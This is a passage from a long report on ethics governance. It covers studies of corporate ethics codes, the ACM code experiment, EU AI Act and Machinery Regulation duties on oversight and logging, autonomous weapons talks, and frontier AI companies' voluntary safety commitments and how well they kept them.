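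The researchers in another study concluded too much from a weak result. Participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a report and wanted them to sign it and destroy the correct figures. Half learned that the company's code protected employees who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%, and the researchers concluded that codes were not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz replied that the experiment showed only that the boss had more influence than the code, though that is still important to someone deciding whether to rely on a code.

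Results at Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam were more encouraging. Six months after it introduced a code, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%, according to the airport's own records. Vehicle damage is better evidence than opinions, but the comparison was with the airport's own past, so better weather or a new repair policy could have caused the drop.

### Managers matter more than the document

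Kaptein then tried to find out why some codes work and others do not. *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) surveyed 2,390 employees of large American organisations about how often they had seen various kinds of misconduct in the past year, such as misleading customers or sexual harassment. The employees also described their employer's code and how managers treated it.

Kaptein's study found that whether a code existed accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reported misconduct. The quality of communication about the code mattered more. Reported misconduct was most strongly linked to whether employees thought their own supervisors set reasonable targets, behaved well themselves and would respond to wrongdoing. In the published version, *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), all the factors together explained 32% of the differences. After allowing for the other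 factors, Kaptein found slightly more reported misconduct where a code existed. This may be because employees become cynical about a code that their managers ignore, or because a code teaches them to recognise misconduct.

The survey probably exaggerates the importance of managers. The same people rated their managers and reported the misconduct, so an employee with a grievance could rate a manager poorly and also report more misconduct. One question about managers was whether they would ever authorise unethical conduct, which is very close to the outcome Kaptein wanted to explain.

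Researchers who pooled many studies disagree about whether having a code helps by itself. A 2010 analysis by Kish-Gephart and colleagues linked having a code to worse intentions and behaviour, according to *Effective, but not all the time*, a later experimental paper. A dissertation on corporate crime, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, reports a positive effect. Both analyses support enforcing codes, though *Good apples in good barrels* notes that the pooled evidence for strong enforcement comes from a limited number of studies.

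### The ACM code experiment

In 2018, a team at North Carolina State University used random assignment, which removes selection bias, to test a code of ethics for software developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had just revised the code for the first time since 1992 and described it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the experiment, for which the team recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

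Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short cases and, for each, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most came from questions that developers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

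Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 cases. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. In that case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. The result did not change when the team excluded students who had spent hardly any time on the page showing the code.

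Emerson Murphy-Hill said in the university's announcement, "We were unable to find any effect" (NC State, 2018). That wording is accurate, because a null result does not show that there was no effect. With groups of 49 and 56 people, a rough calculation suggests that a single test would reliably detect a difference of about 27 percentage points but would usually miss one of 10 points, which would still matter in a profession with millions of members. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

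The control group had read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only what the ACM code added to a general reminder to be ethical. Of the 105 professionals, 39 already knew that the ACM had a code, which could have shrunk any difference between the groups.

A more fundamental limitation is that participants read a code once and answered questions immediately. Kaptein and Schwartz had called this kind of test "rather simplistic", because a code may work slowly, through training, repetition and discipline. A code can also give an employee a respectable reason to refuse an order, which the experiment did not test because it included no boss giving orders. But participants also risked nothing by giving honest answers. If reading a code does not change what people say they would do in that setting, it is unlikely to change what they do when honesty could lose them a promotion.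 The experiment does not settle whether an organisation could make a code effective, but it is strong evidence that publishing one is not enough.

None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples from the news may influence developers more than principles do. This is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

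### What holds developers back

Developers need time, authority and some protection from their employer to act on a principle. At Volkswagen, software engineers objected to their managers about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. A clearer principle against deceiving regulators would have added little, since the engineers already knew that something was wrong. They had neither the power to stop the project nor a safe way to report it to someone who could.

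Fear also makes the subject hard to study. McNamara and colleagues first interviewed software engineering researchers in person about ethical decisions they had made, but concluded that participants might not remember such decisions or might be uncomfortable discussing them. They switched to a remote questionnaire and based most of its cases on dilemmas that developers had posted online. Interviews may therefore understate how often developers face pressure to do something wrong.

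Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed developers and managers at three Finnish health-care startups, where time and incentives were the problem. They chose health care because they expected companies there to take ethics more seriously. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) summarises the results. The developers recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it, and they had no plans for dealing with unexpected behaviour by their systems. When asked about responsibility, one answered, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule."

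Three startups cannot represent the industry, and large AI companies have since hired specialists in safety and ethics. But the answer about the schedule shows a problem that more staff might not solve. The developer had a duty to meet a deadline, and a manager would notice if it slipped. Transparency work had no deadline and no manager checking on it, so the schedule took priority. A company could change this by requiring an explanation of the system's decisions before release and naming a person who can delay the launch until it is ready.

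### Does AI lack what made medical ethics work?

Several of the best-known sets of AI principles borrow from medical ethics, including those of the EU's expert group. In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that the borrowing would disappoint, because AI lacks the institutions that give medical principles their force. Corrêa and colleagues set out three of the differences:

- **Common goals:** doctors share the aim of restoring and maintaining health, whereas market demand sets the goals of AI developers.
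- **Tradition:** medicine has a long history of oaths and declarations that define good conduct, and AI has nothing comparable.
- **Accountability:** a doctor can lose the licence to practise, but in most countries anyone may write software, and bodies such as the ACM and the IEEE cannot stop them.

Mittelstadt also listed a fourth difference, that medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice and AI development does not. For example, hospitals that accept informed consent can apply it with a consent form and a procedure for explaining the risks, whereas two AI companies that accept fairness may measure it in incompatible ways.

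The point about shared goals is the least convincing. Many doctors and most drug companies also work for money, and their interests can conflict with those of patients. People can also obey a common rule without sharing a moral purpose. The owners of nuclear power plants are in business to sell electricity, yet their voluntary safety body became one of the most successful examples of self-regulation.

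A second reply is that AI may be at an earlier stage than medicine, whose principles also had little force at first. Judges at Nuremberg set out rules for experiments on people in 1947, but the US Public Health Service continued to study untreated syphilis in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, until 1972. Congress passed a law on the protection of research subjects in 1974. However, this history is a better defense of what AI principles could become than of what they are now. It also partly supports Mittelstadt's case, because medicine's principles became effective when institutions and laws enforced them.

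Accountability is the strongest of the four points. Corrêa and colleagues ask who could be held to standards if programmers are not a regulated profession. A legislature can place the duty on the company that sells the system, as product safety law has long done for machines, without licensing every programmer. This may suit AI better than the medical model, since hundreds of people can work on one system and no single developer may be able to make it safe.

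Corrêa and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call for regulation. They think AI ethics should copy how bioethics entered the law, more than its list of principles. They also note that philosophers within bioethics have long criticised reasoning from fixed principles. Norman Daniels, for example, preferred to let judgments about new cases change how people understand the principles. If Corrêa and colleagues are right, the four principles of medical ethics do not fully explain its success.

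### Voluntary rules that changed conduct

The nuclear body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American industry set up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care, relying on a study by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Most importantly, a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed INPO. INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO's standards were voluntary, but a plant owner who ignored them ran a serious risk of action by the commission.

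Gatekeepers who are not regulators can have a similar effect, because they control something that people need. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a clinical trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public register at the start. Researchers need to publish, and registrations rose steeply around the deadline in September 2005. The requirement was also easier to enforce than a principle of openness, because editors only had to check whether a trial had a registration number.

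Research funders have the same kind of power. In 1966 the US Public Health Service began to require that a committee review research on people before the agency would fund it. Institutions that wanted grants set up committees, years before Congress required them by law. But the rule applied only to those who received the agency's money, and the agency's own Tuskegee study continued for another six years.

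Buyers can also make a voluntary standard mandatory in practice. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A supplier that refused risked losing one of its largest customers. As with Responsible Care, though, a certificate shows that a company has a management system, which doesn't by itself mean it pollutes less. Hospitals that buy care robots could avoid this problem by requiring a specific feature, such as an event recorder that meets a stated level of IEEE 7001.

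### Conditions for a voluntary code to work

The studies support five conditions, some more firmly than others. Successful programmes tended to meet several at once, so it is hard to tell which are essential. The Roboethics Roadmap's conditions for implementation included transparency and periodic review, but no penalty.

- **A named duty-holder.** Someone must be responsible for each requirement, as the researcher is for registering a trial. The evidence here is mostly from cases, since none of the studies compared codes with and without one.
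- **Checkable requirements.** An outsider must be able to tell whether the duty-holder has complied, and the requirement must concern the result that matters. Responsible Care asked for less pollution without stating how much less. The same condition limits audits of AI companies' commitments.
- **Outside monitoring.** Companies that assess themselves can overstate their progress. But outside certification had no detectable effect on chemical plants, so monitoring probably needs the other conditions to work.
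- **A cost for breach.** The cost can be a lost grant, publication, customer or licence. Pooled studies of company codes support enforcement, and the contrast between INPO and Responsible Care points the same way.
- **People with power to act.** Kaptein's survey links good conduct to managers much more than to documents. An engineer who finds a danger needs the authority to stop the work, or protected access to someone who has it.

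## 2021 to 2026: which robot-era ideas entered EU law

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed two laws that address many of the same issues as the early robot codes, but with penalties. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines with moving parts, including most robots. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems with or without a body. By December 2026 EU law had a counterpart to all five requests in the 2006 Roadmap and to some of the European Parliament's 2017 proposals, but most of the new duties did not apply yet. Most of the resemblance comes from older laws on machinery, vehicles and personal data.

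The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others are high-risk because they keep a regulated product safe and the law on that product requires a check by an outside body. One example is a learned vision system that decides when a warehouse robot stops for a person. If the robot used machine learning only to plan efficient routes, and an ordinary sensor stopped it, the high-risk rules would normally not apply to the learned part.

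### What the law kept and dropped

In the table, "both" means the Roadmap and Parliament.

| Idea | Proposed by | Counterpart in EU law, December 2026 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over a robot's autonomy | Both | AI Act, Article 14: people can override and stop a high-risk system. Machinery Regulation: emergency stops, and no actions beyond the machine's defined task and space | 2027–2028 |
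| Security against misuse | Both | AI Act, Article 15, and Machinery Regulation: protection against tampering | 2027–2028 |
| Black box | Both | AI Act, Article 12, and Machinery Regulation: logs of certain events | 2027–2028 |
| Identification numbers | Both | Machinery Regulation, Article 10: a serial number, if the machine has one | Already required by older machinery law |
| Protection of sensitive data | Both | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 2018 |
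| Reasons for decisions that affect people | Parliament | AI Act, Article 86: a right to an explanation, for listed high-risk uses | December 2027 in practice |
| Robots that people can recognise as robots | Parliament | AI Act, Article 50: people must learn that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | August 2026 |
| Access to source code after an accident | Parliament | Machinery Regulation: authorities can demand code to check compliance | January 2027 |
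| Ethics committee approval before real-world tests | Parliament | AI Act, Articles 60 and 60a: a testing plan agreed with an authority | August 2026 |
| New rules on who pays for damage | Parliament | Product Liability Directive: manufacturers pay for defects without proof of fault | 9 December 2026 |
| Register of advanced robots | Parliament | Dropped | |
| Compulsory insurance and a fund | Parliament | Dropped | |
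| Electronic persons | Parliament | Dropped | |
| Licences for designers and users | Parliament | Dropped | |
| Agency for robotics and AI | Parliament | Dropped | |

Several of the ideas changed on the way into law. Parliament wanted human control "at all times", but Article 14 is more practical and requires oversight in proportion to the risk. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist trusting its output too readily, and stop it. The Machinery Regulation relies less on an attentive human. A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it. Where relevant, it must also tell operators "what it is going to do and why", the closest equivalent in EU law to the questions that users can ask a robot under IEEE 7001.

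The Roadmap's security keys were meant to prevent illegal use, presumably including illegal use by the owner. The Machinery Regulation instead protects safety-critical software from corruption and requires the machine to collect evidence of any changes to that software. These requirements would help catch a hacker but would not stop an owner from using an unaltered robot to spy on a neighbour.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new timetable

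The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Some products could be exempt for much longer, because a model already on sale when the duties begin doesn't have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch a surgical robot in July 2028 and keep selling the same model for years without the logs that the AI Act requires. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

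The Omnibus also took machinery off the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. This removed an overlap described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, in which a robot's AI safety component could have come under both the original act and the Machinery Regulation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few parts of the act still cover high-risk AI in machinery, mainly the definition of high risk, the rules on real-world tests and some amendments to other laws. Surgical robots and robot toys remain directly under the act because medical devices and toys have separate safety laws.

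The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on system design, quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. But the instruction leaves out Article 26, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it and to keep its logs. The Machinery Regulation mainly applies to manufacturers, importers and distributors, so a hospital that buys a learning robot may have fewer duties than one that buys software to prioritise emergency patients. Workplace safety law will still apply to the hospital as an employer.

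The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers must follow the old Machinery Directive and cannot choose between the two, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV). In January 2026, industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the rules on tampering and on one kind of log. They complained in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) that the requirements were unclear and that standards would not arrive until late in the year. Legislators amended the regulation through the Omnibus that July but did not grant the delay. iTeh's catalogue entry *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a standard covering both subjects as still a draft.

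### Who must keep a log

Veruggio had asked for a black box like an aircraft's, and the European Parliament had asked for a record of every transaction. The EU's logging rules cover less content but are much more exact about time.

| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation: tracing log | Machinery Regulation: decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems, except those in machinery | Machines whose safety software someone can change | Machines that learn and have software-based safety systems |
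| What it stores | Events that help people to spot risks and monitor the system | Interventions, and each version of the safety software | Data on safety-related decisions |
| Minimum period | Six months | Five years after each upload | One year after collection |
| Duty-holder | The provider builds in the logging; provider and user each keep the logs they control | The manufacturer designs it in | The manufacturer designs it in |
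| Purpose | Monitoring and compliance | Only to show an authority that the machine complies | Only to show an authority that the machine complies |

Under the European Union's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The act specifies which data to record only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out a face in a crowd. These must at least log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for developers, advises deciding what to record based on the risk assessment and the system's purpose.

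The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that recording "is enabled" and that the decision data "is retained", but it does not specify who must hold the data once the machine is sold.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot, which uses machine learning to detect people, knocks down a visitor in 2029. The decision record should show whether its safety system detected her. The tracing log should show which version of the safety software the robot was running and whether anyone had altered it. An inspector can demand both to check that the robot complied with the regulation. The visitor's lawyer cannot use the same provision, because the data exist "exclusively" for that check. If the visitor waits more than a year to complain, the decision record may no longer exist.

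The Roadmap's comparison with aircraft suggested a different purpose for logs, finding out why an accident happened. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on liability came closer to that idea by recommending "logging by design" where the data would help establish what had gone wrong. It also wanted courts to presume the missing facts against a company that had failed to log them. The AI Act also requires logs, but mainly for another purpose. According to *Recital 71*, part of the act's preamble, records are necessary for assessing compliance and monitoring products after sale.

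The law also has no robot equivalent of an independent air accident investigator. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to an authority, normally within 15 days, and investigate it. The provider therefore investigates first, although it has the most to lose from the findings. Before telling the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry.

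The 2026 paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who is doing what. A log might show that the delivery robot displayed a warning, but not that the nurse on duty thought a technician was dealing with it. The objection is sound, but recording more of what staff do would also increase surveillance of them.

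Some robots that the Genoa group had in mind may not need a recorder. The Machinery Regulation excludes most household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners, and the status of a more capable home robot could depend on whether authorities regard it as an appliance. Since July 2024, EU law has required every new car to have an event recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking for the seconds around a crash. This is close to the recorder of 2006, but the rule came from road safety law, and carmakers were fitting such recorders before the Roadmap existed.

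### Where the ideas came from

The next table applies the three tests of influence to the ideas that entered EU law. "Indirect" means at least one other document came between the robot text and the law.

| Idea | Citation | Carrier | Distinctive match | Likely older or common source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Indirect | Roboticists in the Commission's AI expert group | No | Emergency stops; data protection law |
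| Security | None known | None known | No | Computer security |
| Black box | Indirect | Parliament | Partial | Aviation; product safety; police data law |
| Identification numbers | None known | None known | No | Machinery law of 1989 |
| Sensitive data | None known | None known | No | Data protection law of 1995 |
| Reasons for decisions | Indirect | Parliament | No | Data protection law of 1995 |
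| Recognisable robots | Indirect | Roboticists in the expert group | Partial | Early laws on chatbots |
| Source code | Indirect | Parliament | Partial | Technical files in product safety law |
| Approval of tests | Indirect | Parliament | No | Medical research |
| Liability | Indirect | Parliament | No | Product liability law of 1985 |

Long, indirect chains of citations connect the AI Act to the earlier robot texts. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act mentioned Parliament's October 2020 resolutions on AI, and the resolution on AI ethics listed the 2017 robot resolution among its references. The Act's preamble also recalls the seven requirements in the expert group's 2019 guidelines, which begin with human oversight. These citations show that the Act's drafters could have known the robot texts, but not that any particular article came from one.

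Parliament could plausibly have brought robot-era ideas into the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, because it negotiated both laws with national governments. But it is a large institution, and the 2019 election had replaced many of the members who voted on the robot resolution.

Older law better explains several rows. The EU's first machinery directive, of 1989, already required emergency stops and required a machine's serial number, if it had one, to be marked on it. The Genoa group's 2006 request for robots to have serial numbers partly repeated this rule. The 1995 data protection directive gave people some protection against purely automated decisions and a right to know the logic involved. Engineers and lawyers who drafted the newer laws would have known these rules from their daily work.

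The most detailed part of Article 12 of the AI Act, its list of what biometric identification systems must log, resembles a 2016 EU directive on police data more closely than it resembles the robot recorder. The directive requires automated systems to log when someone consulted personal data and, as far as possible, who it was. The AI Act's list covers times, databases and the names of the people who checked a match.

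The Machinery Regulation's requirement to record data on machines' decisions is the strongest candidate for a rule influenced by robot-era ideas. Parliament had asked for the logic of a robot's decisions, and the regulation requires data on the "safety related decision-making process", which is more specific than a general duty to keep logs. But the requirement may have arisen independently, since safety engineers would also want to know why a learning machine had failed to stop. Without a draft or memoir linking the requirement to Parliament's request, the evidence is suggestive at best.

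The duty to disclose AI is the next strongest example of a robot-era idea that entered EU law. The British group wrote in 2010 that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and Parliament repeated the idea in its charter. The expert group's 2019 guidelines included a right to know when one is dealing with an AI system, and the AI Act built on those guidelines. The evidence is weakest for the charter's influence on the guidelines, because by 2019 many people who had never read a robot code were worried about chatbots that posed as humans.

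### Liability without electronic persons

Parliament asked in 2017 whether robots needed strict liability or a new approach based on who could have reduced the risk. The EU partly answered this with the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The directive replaces one from 1985, explicitly covers software, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

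If a shelf-stocking robot breaks a supermarket customer's foot, she must still prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. This could give her access to the robot's logs, though courts may have to decide how that fits with the word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect if one is likely. It must also consider the robot's ability to keep learning after sale, so the manufacturer cannot simply blame what the robot learned.

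If the cause was poor training by the supermarket's staff, her position is weaker. National law governs that claim and often requires her to prove fault. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Parliament's idea that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the length of the training also never became law.

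The 2024 directive removes much of the remaining case for electronic persons. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative, so there is normally a company to pay. If none of them is liable or all are bankrupt, member states can choose to set up compensation schemes, similar to the fund Parliament proposed. The EU did not adopt compulsory insurance for robots. The expert group on liability had already concluded in 2019 that machines did not need legal personality.

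### Licences, a register and an agency

Licences for designers did not fit the way the EU regulates products. Its safety laws cover the machine and the manufacturer's procedures, regardless of who designed the machine. A company can sell a robot if it completes the required assessment and signs a declaration that the robot complies. For learning systems that perform safety functions, an outside body must take part in the assessment. If a robot does not comply, authorities can fine the company and recall the product.

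Parliament wanted the robot register partly so that anyone could look up a machine's number and find the fund that would pay for its damage. Without the funds, the register lost that purpose. The AI Act has an EU database, but it lists types of high-risk system by use, such as hiring software, and does not include robots merely because they are robots. In 2026, the European Union simplified registration for systems that have a listed use but that their providers judge not to be high-risk.

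Drones are an exception. In 2017 Parliament asked the Commission to examine compulsory tracking and identification of drones. EU aviation law now requires the operators of most drones to register, and many drones must broadcast an identification number and their position in flight. Aviation authorities already kept registers of aircraft, and the United States had started one for small drones in 2015, so the registration rule probably comes more from aviation practice than from robot ethics.

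The AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, is a partial successor to the proposed agency. Parliament had imagined an agency with its own budget that would mainly advise and monitor. The AI Office is less independent because it is a department of the Commission, but it has far stronger powers. Under the Omnibus, it can enter business premises, order access to AI systems, appoint outside experts and impose fines. It supervises general-purpose models and the systems their developers build on them.

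However, the Omnibus excludes AI in machinery and other regulated products from the AI Office's exclusive powers over systems. If a company builds a humanoid robot on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the robot. Parliament wanted one body with expertise in both. The division makes sense because factory inspectors already know machines, but if the model's reasoning caused an accident, the AI Office and national authorities might have to work closely together.

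### Armed robots

The Roadmap asked only for debate and working groups on military robots, and the EU's newer laws mostly exclude these robots. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The usual justification is that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law governs the conduct of war. A company that sells the same system to farmers and to an army must still make the civilian version comply with the Act.

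The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes, so its safety requirements do not cover an armed police robot. The AI Act can still apply if police use such a robot in particular ways, such as to recognise faces. Neither law has an equivalent of the rule in Parliament's users' licence against turning a robot into a weapon, which leaves that to criminal and firearms law.

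Since 2021, EU law has barred the European Defence Fund from paying for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of "meaningful human control". The phrase came from arms control campaigners, who had used it since 2013, rather than from the robot codes.

Robot ethicists helped start the international debate on autonomous weapons, mainly as campaigners. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which later helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaigners could draw little from the British and Korean codes, which exempted military uses.

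United Nations talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2019 the participating states endorsed 11 guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to machines. That principle resembles the main rule of the robot codes, but the laws of war already placed their duties on people and states.

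The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and Russia and the United States have opposed a binding one. In December 2024, though, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further consultations, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The negotiators were to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. A new protocol to the existing treaty takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, so no international agreement specifically on autonomous weapons was binding in December 2026.

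## 2023 to 2026: frontier AI safety commitments

In July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, seven companies that build the largest AI models (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments they had negotiated with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

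In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-made images and sound, and publish what each major model could and could not do. They intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without naming anyone to audit the companies.

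That November, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government published their statement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, through misuse or loss of control. It assigns developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Like the Fukuoka declaration of 2004, it sets no requirements that a company could breach.

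The companies went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025, with thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds, which was the firmest promise in any of the voluntary texts. Governments in Seoul agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies' commitments let each company set its own.

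### A threshold, a test and a response

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The May 2025 release of its model Claude Opus 4 shows how such a framework works.

Under the version of the policy then in force, a model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. In one test, Anthropic asked small groups to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stronger protections the policy required. These included filters that check questions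 and answers for weapons content in real time, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

The table compares this with the third British principle of 2010, under which makers should use design processes that assure a robot's safety and security.

| | Anthropic's policy on weapons, May 2025 | Third British principle, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A model that could significantly help people with basic training | Nothing specific, since the principle covers every robot |
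| How anyone finds out | Trials with and without the model, and attacks by experts | Not specified |
| What must follow | Stronger filters and security | A process that assures safety |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a named safety officer | Not specified |

An engineer could act on Anthropic's version more easily. But "significantly" still requires judgment, and Anthropic set the threshold, ran the test and decided what the result meant. The policy is also much narrower than the British principles. It covers weapons and other extreme dangers, so it would not apply to a talking toy that exploits a lonely child, as the British principles would.

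### Where the new texts came from

None of the White House, Bletchley or Seoul texts cites a roboethics document. The White House text names only one framework, a guide to AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency, and comes closest to discussing robots in a request to test whether models can control physical systems. The Bletchley Declaration lists "appropriate human oversight" among the issues to address, but that phrase was already common in AI principles by 2023. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

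People involved in the commitments also point to AI safety as their source. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who now runs Anthropic, dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016 and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses an office-cleaning robot as an example. The 2017 Asilomar principles, which include planning against catastrophic risks, are closer to the Seoul commitments than any robot code is.

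A few people connect the two traditions. Yi Zeng, one of the reviewers who graded AI companies' safety in 2026, also belonged to the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, which drew on UNESCO's robot report. But the reviewers do not write the company promises they grade.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. They searched what each of the 16 signatories had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

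The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed much later than the others. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. They did best on marking AI-made images and sound, scoring 92%, but many earned those points automatically because they made no models that generate images or sound. A company could gain up to four of its 30 points this way.

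The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations. That is modest for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

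The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. This would be the same selection bias that affected the studies of chemical companies. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

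### Tracking the Seoul promises

The Seoul deadline passed in February 2025. That March, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and compares companies' safety policies, counted ten of the 16 original signatories as having published a framework, including xAI, whose framework was only a draft. The count covers only whether a company published a framework, and a company could meet the deadline with one that committed it to very little.

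Two signatories were still behind more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu, had no published framework. It also advised the French company Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. The commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline.

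Companies have also disputed what their promises required. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that four developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release, and that three had not done so by April 2024. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a safety report. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had described the first version as experimental, an exception that a company could claim for almost any early release.

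### The AI Safety Index

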